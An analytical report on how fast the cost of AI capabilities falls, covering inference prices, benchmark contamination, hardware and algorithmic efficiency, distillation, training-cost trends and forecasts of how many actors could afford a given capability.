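All of these estimates except the matched-model index depend on benchmark scores, which can rise without ability improving. Benchmark questions may be in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, or a developer may train a model to do well on a popular test. Appenzeller, of the investment firm a16z, warned of both problems with MMLU in an early estimate that prices were falling tenfold a year. If cheap new models have inflated scores, they appear to reach a given level of ability before they actually do, and the estimates overstate how fast the price of that ability is falling.

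Zhu looked for signs that newer models had seen the questions in the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models on the capability scale. Zhu could test nine of them, and six behaved differently for models from different years. Prior exposure to the questions would produce this pattern, but so could other differences between the models. Removing the six benchmarks barely changed the ranking of models but slowed the estimated fall in price from 1.7× to 1.4× a year, though this method left too much uncertainty to establish that the rate had changed. When Zhu treated each capability estimate as exact, the rate dropped from 2.4× to 1.5×.

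A hedonic index depends on how far apart the models are, so the price trend could change while the ranking stayed the same. Whether model A is slightly better or far better than model B makes a large difference to the price of quality. Developers who defend a benchmark by showing that it ranks models correctly have therefore not shown that it is suitable for measuring prices.

Contamination would have to be extreme to account for the whole fall in costs. At 13× a year, costs fall about 2,200-fold in three years. If inflated scores made the final cost of a real level of ability look ten times too low, the true fall would be about 220-fold, which is still about 6× a year. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that Roodman and Emberson also think training for the test can't explain the result on its own.

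Prices can also mislead because they differ from costs. AI companies have raised a great deal of money from investors and may sell below cost to win customers. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, objected that the decline would look much flatter if they added the companies' losses to the price. But a subsidy that stayed at the same share of cost wouldn't change the rate, because it would lower the first and last prices by the same proportion. Only a growing subsidy makes the price fall faster than the cost. If sellers charged twice their costs at the start of a three-year period and half their costs at the end, prices would fall by a factor four times as large as costs would. A true rate of 8.2× a year would then look like 13×.

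Open-weight models provide a partial check, since any company with suitable chips can sell access to them. MIRI's *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* explains that in a competitive market, a seller who charges much more than the cost of serving a model will lose customers to a cheaper rival, so the lowest price should be close to that cost. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given GPQA Diamond score fell 4.6× a year for open-weight models, not much less than the 5.3× for all models. On the mock AIME, however, the price fell 4.7× a year for open-weight models and 11.7× for all models. Changes in sellers' margins could explain part of that difference, but so could faster technical progress in closed models.

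Outsiders can't easily tell whether a price cut reflects lower costs, a lower profit margin or both, because the published price is the same in each case. For example, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) credits efficiency improvements for Luna's 80% price cut, while Axios also points to pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models.

Published prices also overstate what many customers pay, because there are discounts for large orders, for work that can wait and for text that the system has already processed. Luna's price for cached input, for example, is a tenth of its normal input price. If such discounts have grown, the prices customers actually pay have fallen faster than estimated.

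### Choosing a rate for a forecast of access

To forecast when a capability will fit a given budget, you need to know the lowest cost of completing a task by any available method. The estimates by Gundlach and colleagues and by Roodman and Emberson come closest to this figure. Without a more specific estimate, a forecaster could assume that the price falls 5× a year in a slow case and 13× a year in a fast one. For a task that resembles a maths exam, the fast case could be as high as 19×. For long software tasks, the evidence is too limited to support even 5× with much confidence.

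These rates assume that the user keeps switching to the cheapest model. Roodman and Emberson acknowledge that real users don't do this and so save less, Pplware reports. A company that has built its product around one model may stay with it for years. Someone with little money who needs a particular capability has a stronger reason to look for the cheapest option, so the assumption is more realistic for forecasting who could get a dangerous capability.

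Zhu's hedonic index is useful for purposes such as estimating how much AI output an economy buys after adjusting for price and quality. It would give misleading dates for access because an actor needs only one affordable model, however expensive the others are. The matched-model rate applies to a customer who keeps buying the same model from the same seller. The hospital that can't replace its approved model would save only about 7% a year if it paid the list price. To get the full benefit of cheaper chips, it would have to run the model itself or find a seller who passed on the savings.

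Whether to use prices or costs depends on how the actor gets the capability. Someone who buys answers from a company benefits from any subsidy while it lasts. Someone who runs an open-weight model on rented chips pays close to the full cost, so the open-weight rates of about 4.6× are the safer choice in that case.

### Why the best model keeps getting more expensive to run

While each fixed score got cheaper, the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose by 3× to 18× a year in Gundlach and colleagues' data. Both trends can hold at once if each new record takes much more computing work than the last. In the example below, the cost of any given score falls tenfold every year, but each new record needs 100 times as much inference as the previous one:

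| Score | Cost this year | Cost next year | Cost in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (this year's record) | $10 | $1 | $0.10 |
| 75% (next year's record) | — | $100 | $10 |
| 85% (the record in two years) | — | — | $1,000 |

The cost in each row falls tenfold a year, but the cost of the current record rises from $10 to $100 to $1,000. A buyer with $10 can afford the best model this year. The same buyer will be able to afford next year's record one year after it appears, and the following year's record two years after it appears. If this pattern continued and the budget stayed at $10, the buyer would fall further behind the frontier every year.

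Higher spending accounts for much of the recent progress on some benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues found that GPQA Diamond scores rose about half as fast at a constant cost as they did overall, counting only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. On the mock AIME, progress at a constant cost was only about 15% slower than overall progress, and a model that cost $0.10 to run could match what a $1.00 model had achieved roughly three months earlier.

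The exact rate at which record costs rise is uncertain because it is estimated from only seven record-setting models for GPQA Diamond and five for each of the other benchmarks. Some costs have been very high, such as the roughly $3,000 per task that OpenAI spent running o3 on its highest setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

The last few points of performance still cost a great deal in 2026. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared new models on an index that combines many tests. Claude Fable 5 led with 60 points, as The Decoder also reports, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 at $1.04 per task, about a third of Fable 5's cost. Luna scored 51 for about 80% less than Sol, or roughly $0.21 per task. After OpenAI's price cut at the end of the month, Luna would have cost about $0.04 per task. At that price, the top score would have cost about 75 times as much as a score nine points lower.

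The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that relying on more inference places a lasting burden on AI progress, because users pay for inference on every task, whereas developers pay for training only once. Epoch AI replies that the burden may not last, since the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. The table is consistent with both points, as a task that needs a new capability is expensive when the capability first appears and much cheaper a year or two later.

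This also affects how researchers test for dangerous capabilities. In the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier points out that reasoning models often do better when more is spent on running them. In the example above, an evaluator spending $10 per task next year would find no model that scores 75%, although one could do so at $100 per task. A year later, anyone could get that performance for $10 per task. Evaluators who want early warning therefore need to spend much more per task than the people whose future access worries them.

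## What makes the price fall: chips, methods and competition

The price of a fixed capability falls when chips get cheaper, when models need less computation for the same result, or when sellers accept a smaller profit. A forecaster needs to know how much each contributes, because some of these sources of decline will last longer than others. Competition can push a price down to roughly the cost of serving the model, while better methods can keep lowering that cost.

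### Splitting the fall into three parts

Gundlach and colleagues estimate how much chips, methods and competition each contribute by comparing open-weight models with the rest of the market. If competition between hosts keeps the price of open-weight models close to cost, that price falls only because technology improves, and any faster fall among closed models comes from shrinking margins. They then divide the yearly rate at which open-weight prices fall by the yearly improvement in hardware to estimate the contribution of better methods.

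Their tables give rates for all models and for open-weight models, but not for closed models alone. The competition row below therefore divides the rate for all models by the rate for open-weight ones.

| Annual reduction factor | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Open-weight models | 4.6× | 4.7× |
| Competition (all models ÷ open-weight) | 1.15× | 2.5× |
| Hardware | 1.43× | 1.43× |
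| Methods (open-weight ÷ hardware) | 3.2× | 3.3× |

The effects of competition, hardware and methods multiply to give the overall rate at which the price falls. On a logarithmic scale, methods account for about 70% of the fall on GPQA Diamond and competition for 9%. On the mock AIME, methods account for 48% and competition for 37%.

Using the 1.3× that Rahman actually found for hardware raises the contribution of methods from 3.2× to 3.5× on GPQA Diamond and from 3.3× to 3.6× on the mock AIME. This hardly matters, since the 90% interval for the 3.2× estimate runs from 1.5× to 6.8×.

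A bigger problem is that both hardware figures measure only operations per dollar, so they leave out the faster recent gains in memory and in the links between chips. If hosts' hardware costs fell 2× a year, methods would account for only 2.3× on GPQA Diamond.

The result also depends on looking only at the best offers. Among all open-weight models, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell 1.2× a year, which is less than the hardware gain. Dividing by that gain leaves 0.85×, so there was no measurable progress in methods. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers often had other aims, such as speed or skills that the test doesn't measure. The 3.2× figure is better for forecasting access, which depends only on the best offers.

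### Is the price of an open model really its cost?

Hosts charge noticeably different prices for the same open-weight model, so at least some must charge more than the lowest possible cost. In an early online write-up of the analysis, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues report that a model's creator often charges much more for it than independent hosts such as DeepInfra. Some of the difference is due to speed, because a host that answers quickly serves fewer users per chip. They used the lowest price on the market to limit the effects of both markups and speed. When a reader questioned whether even that price was close to cost, they replied that many hosts probably still set prices with fast answers in mind.

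As with subsidies, hosts' margins distort the estimated rate only if they change. Suppose hosts charged 1.5 times their costs in April 2024, when the data begin, and exactly their costs in November 2025, when they end. The shrinking margin alone would have lowered prices by 1.3× a year, and methods would account for 2.5× a year instead of 3.2×. If hosts had instead sold below cost at first and later stopped, methods would account for more than 3.2×.

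The early write-up provides a partial check because it compares what hosts charged for old and new models at about the same time. All the models ran on current hardware, so the prices needed no adjustment for better chips. The test was MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general-knowledge test MMLU. For open-weight models, the price per token at a given score fell 3× to 4× a year in a regression that included ordinary models as well as the cheapest. It fell about 12× a year when Gundlach and colleagues followed only the cheapest models in each range of scores. Methods probably improved several-fold a year, but the 3× figure is less certain than it appears from its agreement across two benchmarks.

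The estimates for competition are weaker still. A seller charges the same for a token whether the question is about chemistry or geometry, so a general cut in margins should have a similar effect on both tests, but the apparent effect is 1.15× a year on GPQA Diamond and 2.5× on the mock AIME. Over 19 months, 2.5× a year would mean that the markup on closed models fell more than fourfold relative to the markup on open ones. Faster technical progress in closed models could explain part of the gap, and so could chance, since the samples are small and contain different models.

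The one clearer sign of competition is that the price of closed models scoring between 40% and 60% on GPQA Diamond dropped suddenly, while the price of open-weight models in that range did not.

### How models came to need less computing work

Some technical advances reduce the number of parameters a model uses for each token, and others make each parameter cheaper to use. Gundlach and colleagues sort the main techniques into these two groups but don't measure each one separately. Developers usually adopt several at once, so price data can't show how much each contributed.

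Developers can reduce the number of parameters by using the same training compute to train **a smaller model on more text**. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that about 20 tokens per parameter gives the best performance for a fixed amount of training compute. Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B on about 4,500 tokens per parameter. With the same compute, it could have trained a model of about 120 billion parameters at the Chinchilla ratio. The larger model would probably have scored higher, but generating each token would have taken 15 times as much compute.

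**Distillation**, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, also reduces the number of parameters. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the original model's performance with 40% fewer parameters.

How much a small model can keep depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek-R1, which uses 37 billion parameters per token, with smaller Qwen2.5 models trained on its outputs:

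| Model | Parameters used per token | MATH (competition problems) | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97% | 72% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 94% | 62% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 93% | 49% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 84% | 34% |

The 7-billion-parameter model nearly matches R1 on MATH but scores almost a third lower than R1 on GPQA Diamond. A forecaster who measured the savings on MATH would greatly overestimate them for tasks that need broad scientific knowledge.

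A **mixture-of-experts** model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Gundlach and colleagues found that these models offered the best value among open-weight models at higher GPQA Diamond scores. "Dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token, were cheaper at the lowest scores but stopped improving at about 60% correct. Dense models may be cheaper at low scores because each expert has to be a certain size to be useful, so dividing a small model doesn't help. Choosing between experts and moving data to them also adds overhead. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design, because the mixture-of-experts models were often newer and may also have had better training data.

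**Lower precision** makes each parameter cheaper to use. Storing Qwen3-8B with 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers shrinks it from 16 gigabytes to 4, so a chip can read it four times as fast and has more memory left for users' conversations.

**Better software for serving models** gets more tokens out of the same chip. In speculative sampling, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Checking several tokens takes little longer than writing one, because the chip spends most of the time reading parameters. Continuous batching adds a new request as soon as another finishes, instead of waiting for the longest answer in the batch. Other techniques shrink the key-value cache or divide it into small blocks, so a chip can serve more users at once.

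By mid-2025, the cost per parameter had fallen relatively little for the best models. Gundlach and colleagues took this as a sign that known techniques could still make those models cheaper to run.

### Paying for cheaper inference with more training

Developers can make models cheaper to run by spending more on training, using smaller models and more text. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson for Epoch AI that a developer can cut inference compute about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much training compute.

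Suppose a model costs $10 million to train and would cost $200 million to run over its lifetime. If making inference ten times cheaper takes 10 times the training compute, the developer spends an extra $90 million on training and saves $180 million on inference. If it takes 100 times the training compute, the developer spends an extra $990 million for the same saving. The extra training saves money overall when lifetime inference would have cost more than 10 times as much as the original training in the first case, and more than 110 times as much in the second.

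Growing demand can make a capability cheaper even without new inventions, because a developer with more customers can justify more training. People who download the resulting open-weight model also benefit, but costs for those who have to train their own probably won't fall as fast as inference prices.

### How fast training gets cheaper

Estimates of training efficiency measure how much less compute developers need each year to train a model to a given level. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) produced the standard historical estimate from 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. Tadepalli reports that they found the necessary compute halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is a fall of 2.7× a year (interval 1.8× to 6.3×), which people usually round to 3×. The estimate covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns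 to predict text, and not later stages such as training a model to reason.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used more recent models. They combined scores from 38 benchmarks into one capability number for each of 179 models, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

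Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of a developer's methods and data. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained every size in a generation the same way. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same improvement from compute alone would have taken e^(0.297/0.168), or 5.9, times as much compute. They conclude that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 6 each year.

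The result depends heavily on k, which comes from just twelve models. The Llama 2 models alone give 4× a year, and the Llama 3.1 models alone give 20×. The full range of uncertainty is 1× (no progress) to 50×.

A more direct method is to track the lowest training compute needed to reach each capability level over time, as researchers do with prices. For models released between 2023 and 2025, the median fall across capability levels is 16× a year, a figure Epoch AI includes in its collection of estimates. An average that gives more weight to levels with more data is 57× a year.

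Critics reply that this figure comes mostly from a few inefficient models. xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used a lot of compute for their level of ability, so the next developer to match them seemed to have made a huge advance. For example, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level as Grok 3 about a week later with far less compute, and training methods can't have improved that much in a week.

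However, removing both models lowers the average only from 57× to 44× and barely changes the median, so they explain some of the fast rate but not most of it. The larger problem is that many lines are based on only a handful of models, and the rate for one capability level is about 30,000× a year. The median is safer because such extreme values don't affect it much.

Newer models also write long chains of reasoning, which raise their scores without adding to the training compute recorded in the data. Some of the apparent saving in training is therefore offset by higher inference costs for users.

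The last column of the table shows how long a $100 million training run would take to fall to $1 million if hardware also became 1.3× cheaper a year:

| Estimate | Fall in compute per year | Range | Years from $100 million to $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, pre-training only | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× | 3.7 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6× | 1× to 50× | 2.2 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10× | 2× to 50× | 1.8 |
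| Least compute at each level, median | 16× | 2× to 30,000× across levels | 1.5 |
| Least compute at each level, weighted average | 57× | 2× to 30,000× across levels | 1.1 |

Epoch AI tries to include all stages of training in its guess, though little public data exists on the later ones. It also allows for much of the progress coming from better data, for example because developers filter web pages more carefully or have strong models write training examples.

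### Why followers need less compute than leaders

Frontier progress is the extent to which better methods let the leading developers train more capable models with the same compute, while catch-up progress is the reduction in compute another developer needs to match an existing model. Forecasting when others can train to a known level requires the catch-up rate, which the 16× and 57× estimates measure directly.

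Developers who follow a leader know that the result is possible, can read about or reconstruct the methods, and can often train on the leading model's outputs. DeepSeek-R1 followed OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, within months. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

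Copying helps leaders too, since they can read their rivals' papers and study their open-weight models, but distillation more clearly favours followers. Epoch AI thinks it could make up for much of a tenfold disadvantage in compute, though probably not all of it. It cites Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving.

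Distillation can also make training appear to need less compute than it did. Researchers usually count only the compute for training the small model, not the larger one it learns from. DistilBERT took 3% of the compute used to train BERT, but BERT had to be trained first. Including distilled models doesn't always raise the measured rate, though. When Ho, Denain and colleagues added them to their data, the estimate fell from 6× to 5×. They warn that developers often don't disclose distillation, so their main sample may already have included some distilled models.

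The fastest catch-up rates therefore depend on access to a stronger model. If a developer keeps a dangerous capability to itself, others can't distil it and have to rely on general improvements in methods. A slower rate, such as 3× to 6× a year, is then more realistic.

Epoch AI describes evidence that some innovations save a larger share of compute in bigger training runs. A rate measured among leading models could therefore overstate how quickly compute needs fall for a small group training a small model.

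### Differences between developers

A single rate also hides how much developers differ. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the progress that all developers share from the advantages of particular companies. They collected data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, excluding reasoning models, and fitted this equation to their MMLU-Pro scores:

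logit(score) = constant + β × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

They estimated β, the gain from ten times as much compute, at 0.79. Dividing any other effect by β gives the number of tenfold increases in compute that would produce the same gain. The period effect for the newest models was 0.69 compared with the oldest, so reaching the same score with the first period's methods would have taken about 7.5 times as much compute (10^(0.69/0.79)). The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so this is roughly 3.5× a year, close to the historical estimate of 3×.

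The whole gain had appeared by the middle period, which ended in June 2024. The data show no further shared progress in the next nine months, though the estimates aren't precise enough to rule it out.

Differences between developers were much larger. Microsoft matched the performance of small developers outside the main group with about one-sixtieth of the compute, while DeepSeek needed a little under half. Much of Microsoft's advantage probably comes from training on text written by larger models, whose compute the data don't include. Even after adjusting for release date and developer, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. A company's past record is therefore a poor guide to how much its next model will cost to train.

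Efficiency mattered much less at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues attribute roughly 80% to 90% of the top models' performance to training compute, which grew about 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the best models in their first and last periods. That growth figure relies on an outside estimate that GPT-4.5 took 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train. The largest training runs were probably only just passing 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, about a fortieth of that estimate, so the true growth may be far smaller. But compute still explained most of the progress at the frontier when Mertens and colleagues left out all the models that depended on this source.

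Below the frontier, methods made a much larger difference. The compute that major developers needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guessing, fell 50-fold between Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Shared progress and company-specific advantages contributed about equally to this fall. When Mertens and colleagues included smaller developers, the fall was close to 8,000-fold.

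These records show what the most efficient developer achieved, often with help from a larger model. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down and distilling a 15-billion-parameter model, and the compute figure excludes the larger model's training. A group that lacks a strong model to learn from, or the expertise of a company like Nvidia, can count only on the shared part of the progress. For such a group, 3.5× a year is a more realistic rate than one based on the model that reached the score with the least compute.

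## From a falling cost to the number of actors who can pay it

The waiting-time formula gives the date when a given budget can cover the cost of a capability. To estimate how many actors will have the capability by that date, a forecaster also needs to know how many have that much money, whether they could use it well, and whether they need to train a model themselves.

### Large, medium and small budgets

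Pilz and colleagues write their two steps from money to performance as functions. An actor who invests i dollars gets a compute budget of b = H(i) operations, where H stands for hardware price-performance. Training with b operations gives performance p = M(b), where M stands for algorithmic efficiency. Together they make up what Pilz and colleagues call compute investment efficiency, E:

p = E(i) = M(H(i))

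Chips and methods both improve, so at any later time the same investment buys more performance:

Eₜ₊₁(i) > Eₜ(i)

This inequality implies both the performance effect (for a fixed i, p rises) and the access effect (for a fixed p, the required i falls). The model gives only the direction of these changes, so their rates must be measured.

Performance here means a technical measure, such as how well a model predicts text. A capability is something the model can do, such as writing working code. Performance rises smoothly, but a capability can appear suddenly once performance passes some level.

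Pilz and colleagues follow one such capability, X, through three groups. Large compute investors spend heavily to advance the frontier. Secondary actors, such as small AI companies, invest significant sums but don't try to lead. Compute-limited actors are individuals, academics and small collaborations. As efficiency improves, the large investors reach X, then the secondary actors, and eventually individuals. By the time the secondary actors have X, the large investors may already have a more dangerous capability, Y. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz use the term "critical period" for the time before many others can reproduce a new capability, because governments can use that time to prepare.

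### How long a $100 million training run stays out of reach

Suppose it costs $100 million today to train a model with capability X. A secondary actor has $10 million and a small research group has $100,000. If the compute needed keeps falling at the historical rate for pre-training, about 3× a year, and chips become 1.4× cheaper to use, the cost falls 4.2× a year, and the waits are:

- $10 million: ln(10) / ln(4.2) = 1.6 years
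- $100,000: ln(1,000) / ln(4.2) = 4.8 years

Counting from December 2026, the secondary actor could train the model in summer 2028 and the small group in autumn 2031.

Other evidence gives very different rates. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), says that OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 for about $43,000 and that his nanochat project now beats GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests for about $73. The cost has therefore fallen 2.5× a year, including the gains from better chips. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to match an existing model will fall 20× over a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

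| Basis for the rate | Fall in cost per year | Years until $10 million is enough | Years until $100,000 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching GPT-2, 2019–2026 | 2.5× | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| The example above | 4.2× | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| MIRI's 20×, with chips at 1.4× | 28× | 0.7 | 2.1 |

MIRI's interval alone would put the small group's wait anywhere between 1.2 and 6.7 years.

### What changes when budgets, methods and access differ

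The model assumes that every actor's budget stays constant, but leading companies have raised theirs quickly. Pilz and colleagues cite a thirtyfold increase in investment between 2013 and 2021, or about 1.5× a year. Larger budgets let the leaders reach each new capability sooner but don't change the date when $100,000 is enough for X, so everyone else waits longer after it first appears. With costs falling 4.2× a year, each year of 1.5× budget growth adds a little over three months to the lag.

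The model also assumes that all actors benefit equally from better chips and methods. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and training in 2019 but published almost nothing about those of GPT-4 in 2023. Companies that design their own chips also have a cost advantage.

Small developers may benefit less than large ones even from methods that everyone knows. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that makes compute go twice as far in a run of 10¹⁵ FLOP but 1,000 times as far in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. It also reports that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the apparent progress in pre-training to a handful of methods whose benefit grows with scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case, in which better algorithms help only developers with enough compute to take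 advantage of them.

This may partly explain why the cost of matching GPT-2 fell so slowly. If the small group in the example gained 2× a year from better methods instead of 3×, it would wait 6.7 years instead of 4.8.

Finally, the forecasting model assumes that actors can use only AI models they have trained. In practice, they can also pay to use a developer's model, download an open-weight one or steal one. A developer that sells access can still refuse customers and block harmful requests, but it loses that control if someone steals the parameters. Actors who use these routes pay for inference but not training. The date calculated from the training cost is therefore closer to the latest date by which an actor could have the capability than to a best guess, provided that costs keep falling at the assumed rate and the actor has the necessary skills.

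### Turning the cost curve into a count

To get from a cost to a number of actors, the forecaster needs a distribution of budgets. The following one is invented to show the method. Suppose ten organisations could spend at least $100 million on a training run, and the number who could spend at least B dollars is:

N(B) = 10 × ($100 million / B)ᵏ

If k is 1, the number of organisations rises tenfold for every tenfold fall in the budget, so 100 have at least $10 million and 10,000 have at least $100,000. If k is 0.5, the number rises only about threefold each time. Substituting the falling training cost for B gives N = 10 × 4.2ᵏᵗ after t years.

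| Years from now | Training cost | Actors who can pay, k = 1 | Actors who can pay, k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | $24 million | 42 | 20 |
| 2 | $5.7 million | 180 | 42 |
| 3 | $1.3 million | 740 | 86 |
| 4 | $320,000 | 3,100 | 180 |
| 5 | $77,000 | 13,000 | 360 |

Both columns use the same cost curve, but after five years the counts differ by a factor of 36. Halving k slows growth in the number of actors as much as cutting the annual reduction factor from 4.2× to about 2×. Forecasters have put far more work into measuring the reduction factor than into measuring the distribution of budgets.

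Many of these organisations would have the money but not the staff. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50% of those with over $100 million have a capable team, as do 20% of those with $10–100 million, 5% of those with $1–10 million and 1% of those with $100,000 to $1 million. When the cost reaches $100,000, the count for k = 1 is about 160 instead of 10,000.

Kumar and Manning (2025) made a similar calculation from real data in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, but they counted models instead of actors. They projected that the compute used for AI would grow 4.1× a year and that 30–40% of it would go into training models for release. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes in roughly the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest used about 90% of training compute.

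*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count: A Forecast to 2028* estimates how many models will be trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold in the EU's AI Act. Its median forecast rises from 23 models at the end of 2024 to 165 at the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. As more developers pass this fixed threshold, the number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest model's training compute stays at 14 to 16 a year.

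The forecast is sensitive to how concentrated the industry is. If the largest run takes half of all training compute, at most two developers can train at that scale, but if it takes 5%, up to twenty can. Kumar and Manning allowed for any share between 5% and 50%. Their intervals contain all the actual counts from 2020 to 2023, but this is a weak test because they used data from those years to set up the model.

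Counting the models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP also understates how far a fixed capability spreads. GPT-4 was probably the first model to pass that threshold, and better methods now let developers match its capabilities with much less compute, so the count leaves out some models that are as capable as GPT-4.

### Do small budgets catch up with the leaders?

Pilz and colleagues argue that large investors can keep their lead while access spreads, because better chips and methods help them too. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that returns to compute diminish so strongly that models with small budgets will end up almost as good as the best.

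They measure performance by loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text. For each token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the loss is the average over many tokens. It depends on training compute C as follows:

L(C) = A × C^(−α) + L₀, with A = 1,070, α = 0.155 and L₀ = 1.7

L₀ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Increasing compute tenfold removes only 30% of the loss above L₀.

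In their example, a small developer always spends $1,000, which at first buys C₀ = 10²⁰ FLOP. Each year, chips get 1.4 times better and methods 2.8 times better, so the developer's effective compute grows 3.92×. The leader starts with the same budget but raises its spending 3.57× a year, so its effective compute grows 14×. After t years, the difference in loss is:

gap = A × (3.92ᵗ × C₀)^(−α) − A × (14ᵗ × C₀)^(−α)

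Setting the derivative to zero gives the time when the gap is largest:

t = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (α × ln 3.57) = 3.3 years

The table shows what these equations imply. The last column gives the time until a $1,000 budget is enough to match the leader's current loss.

| Year | Leader's spending | Small developer's loss | Leader's loss | Gap | Small developer's lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
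| 0 | $1,000 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 2.12 | 1.92 | 0.20 | 3.1 |
| 10 | $340 million | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 | 9.3 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 1.74 | 1.70 | 0.03 | 14.0 |

The gap in loss between the small developer and the leader shrinks after 3.3 years, even though the leader keeps spending more. However, the small developer reaches each new level of loss later than the leader does, and this lag grows by about eleven months every year. The two papers are therefore less opposed than they seem, because the gap in loss can shrink while the lag grows.

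The gap peaks later if returns diminish more slowly. With an older estimate of α of 0.057, it would keep growing for nearly a decade.

For people who only want to run a model, Gundlach and colleagues expect much faster convergence. They consider a user who can pay one cent per million tokens. Based on the slowest decline in token prices that Cottier and colleagues found, they assume that the size of the model this user can afford to run grows 9× a year. A developer who follows the Chinchilla rule trains larger models on proportionally more text, so training compute grows with the square of model size. If P₀ is the size the user can afford at the start, the model available after t years is worth

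(P₀ × 9ᵗ)² × 2.8ᵗ

in effective training compute, leaving out a constant. Putting this in place of C in the loss equation gives the user's loss, and the gap is:

gap = max(user's loss − leader's loss, 0)

The gap can't go below zero because the user can't run a better model than the best one that exists. The user's effective compute grows about 227× a year and the leader's 14×, so a thousandfold gap would close in two and a half years. If affordable model size grew only 5× a year, closing the gap would take 4.3 years. This calculation leaves out long reasoning, which is a serious omission because longer reasoning is one reason the best models have become more expensive to run.

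Gundlach and colleagues give stronger evidence for running models than for training them. On MMLU-Pro, the best models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had moved much closer to the best models overall. For training, they had to use parameter counts as a rough substitute for compute. The gap appeared to be constant or growing, but the data were inconclusive.

### What the disagreement depends on

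Whether small budgets catch up depends partly on how much a small difference in loss matters. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how many tokens of text an ideal observer who can see both models' predictions needs to identify the better predictor with 95% reliability. The number is about 2.65 divided by the gap in loss. For the gaps in the table, that is 13 tokens when the gap is largest and 30 after ten years, which is still only a sentence or two.

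Small differences in accuracy also compound over long tasks. If a single mistake ruins a 50-step task, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the task 61% of the time, compared with 22% for a model that gets each step right 97% of the time. Gundlach and colleagues likewise find that the leaders' advantage lasts longer when a task requires several correct answers in a row. If a capability appears only above some level of performance, a model just below that level may not have it.

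Performance ceilings help small developers catch up with leaders. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so leaders have had little room to improve since then. In the Meek Models equations, L₀ is such a ceiling, because it is the error that remains when a model predicts human text as well as possible. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their conclusion holds for models that learn from their own synthetic data or by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, so the case for convergence is weakest for the models at today's frontier.

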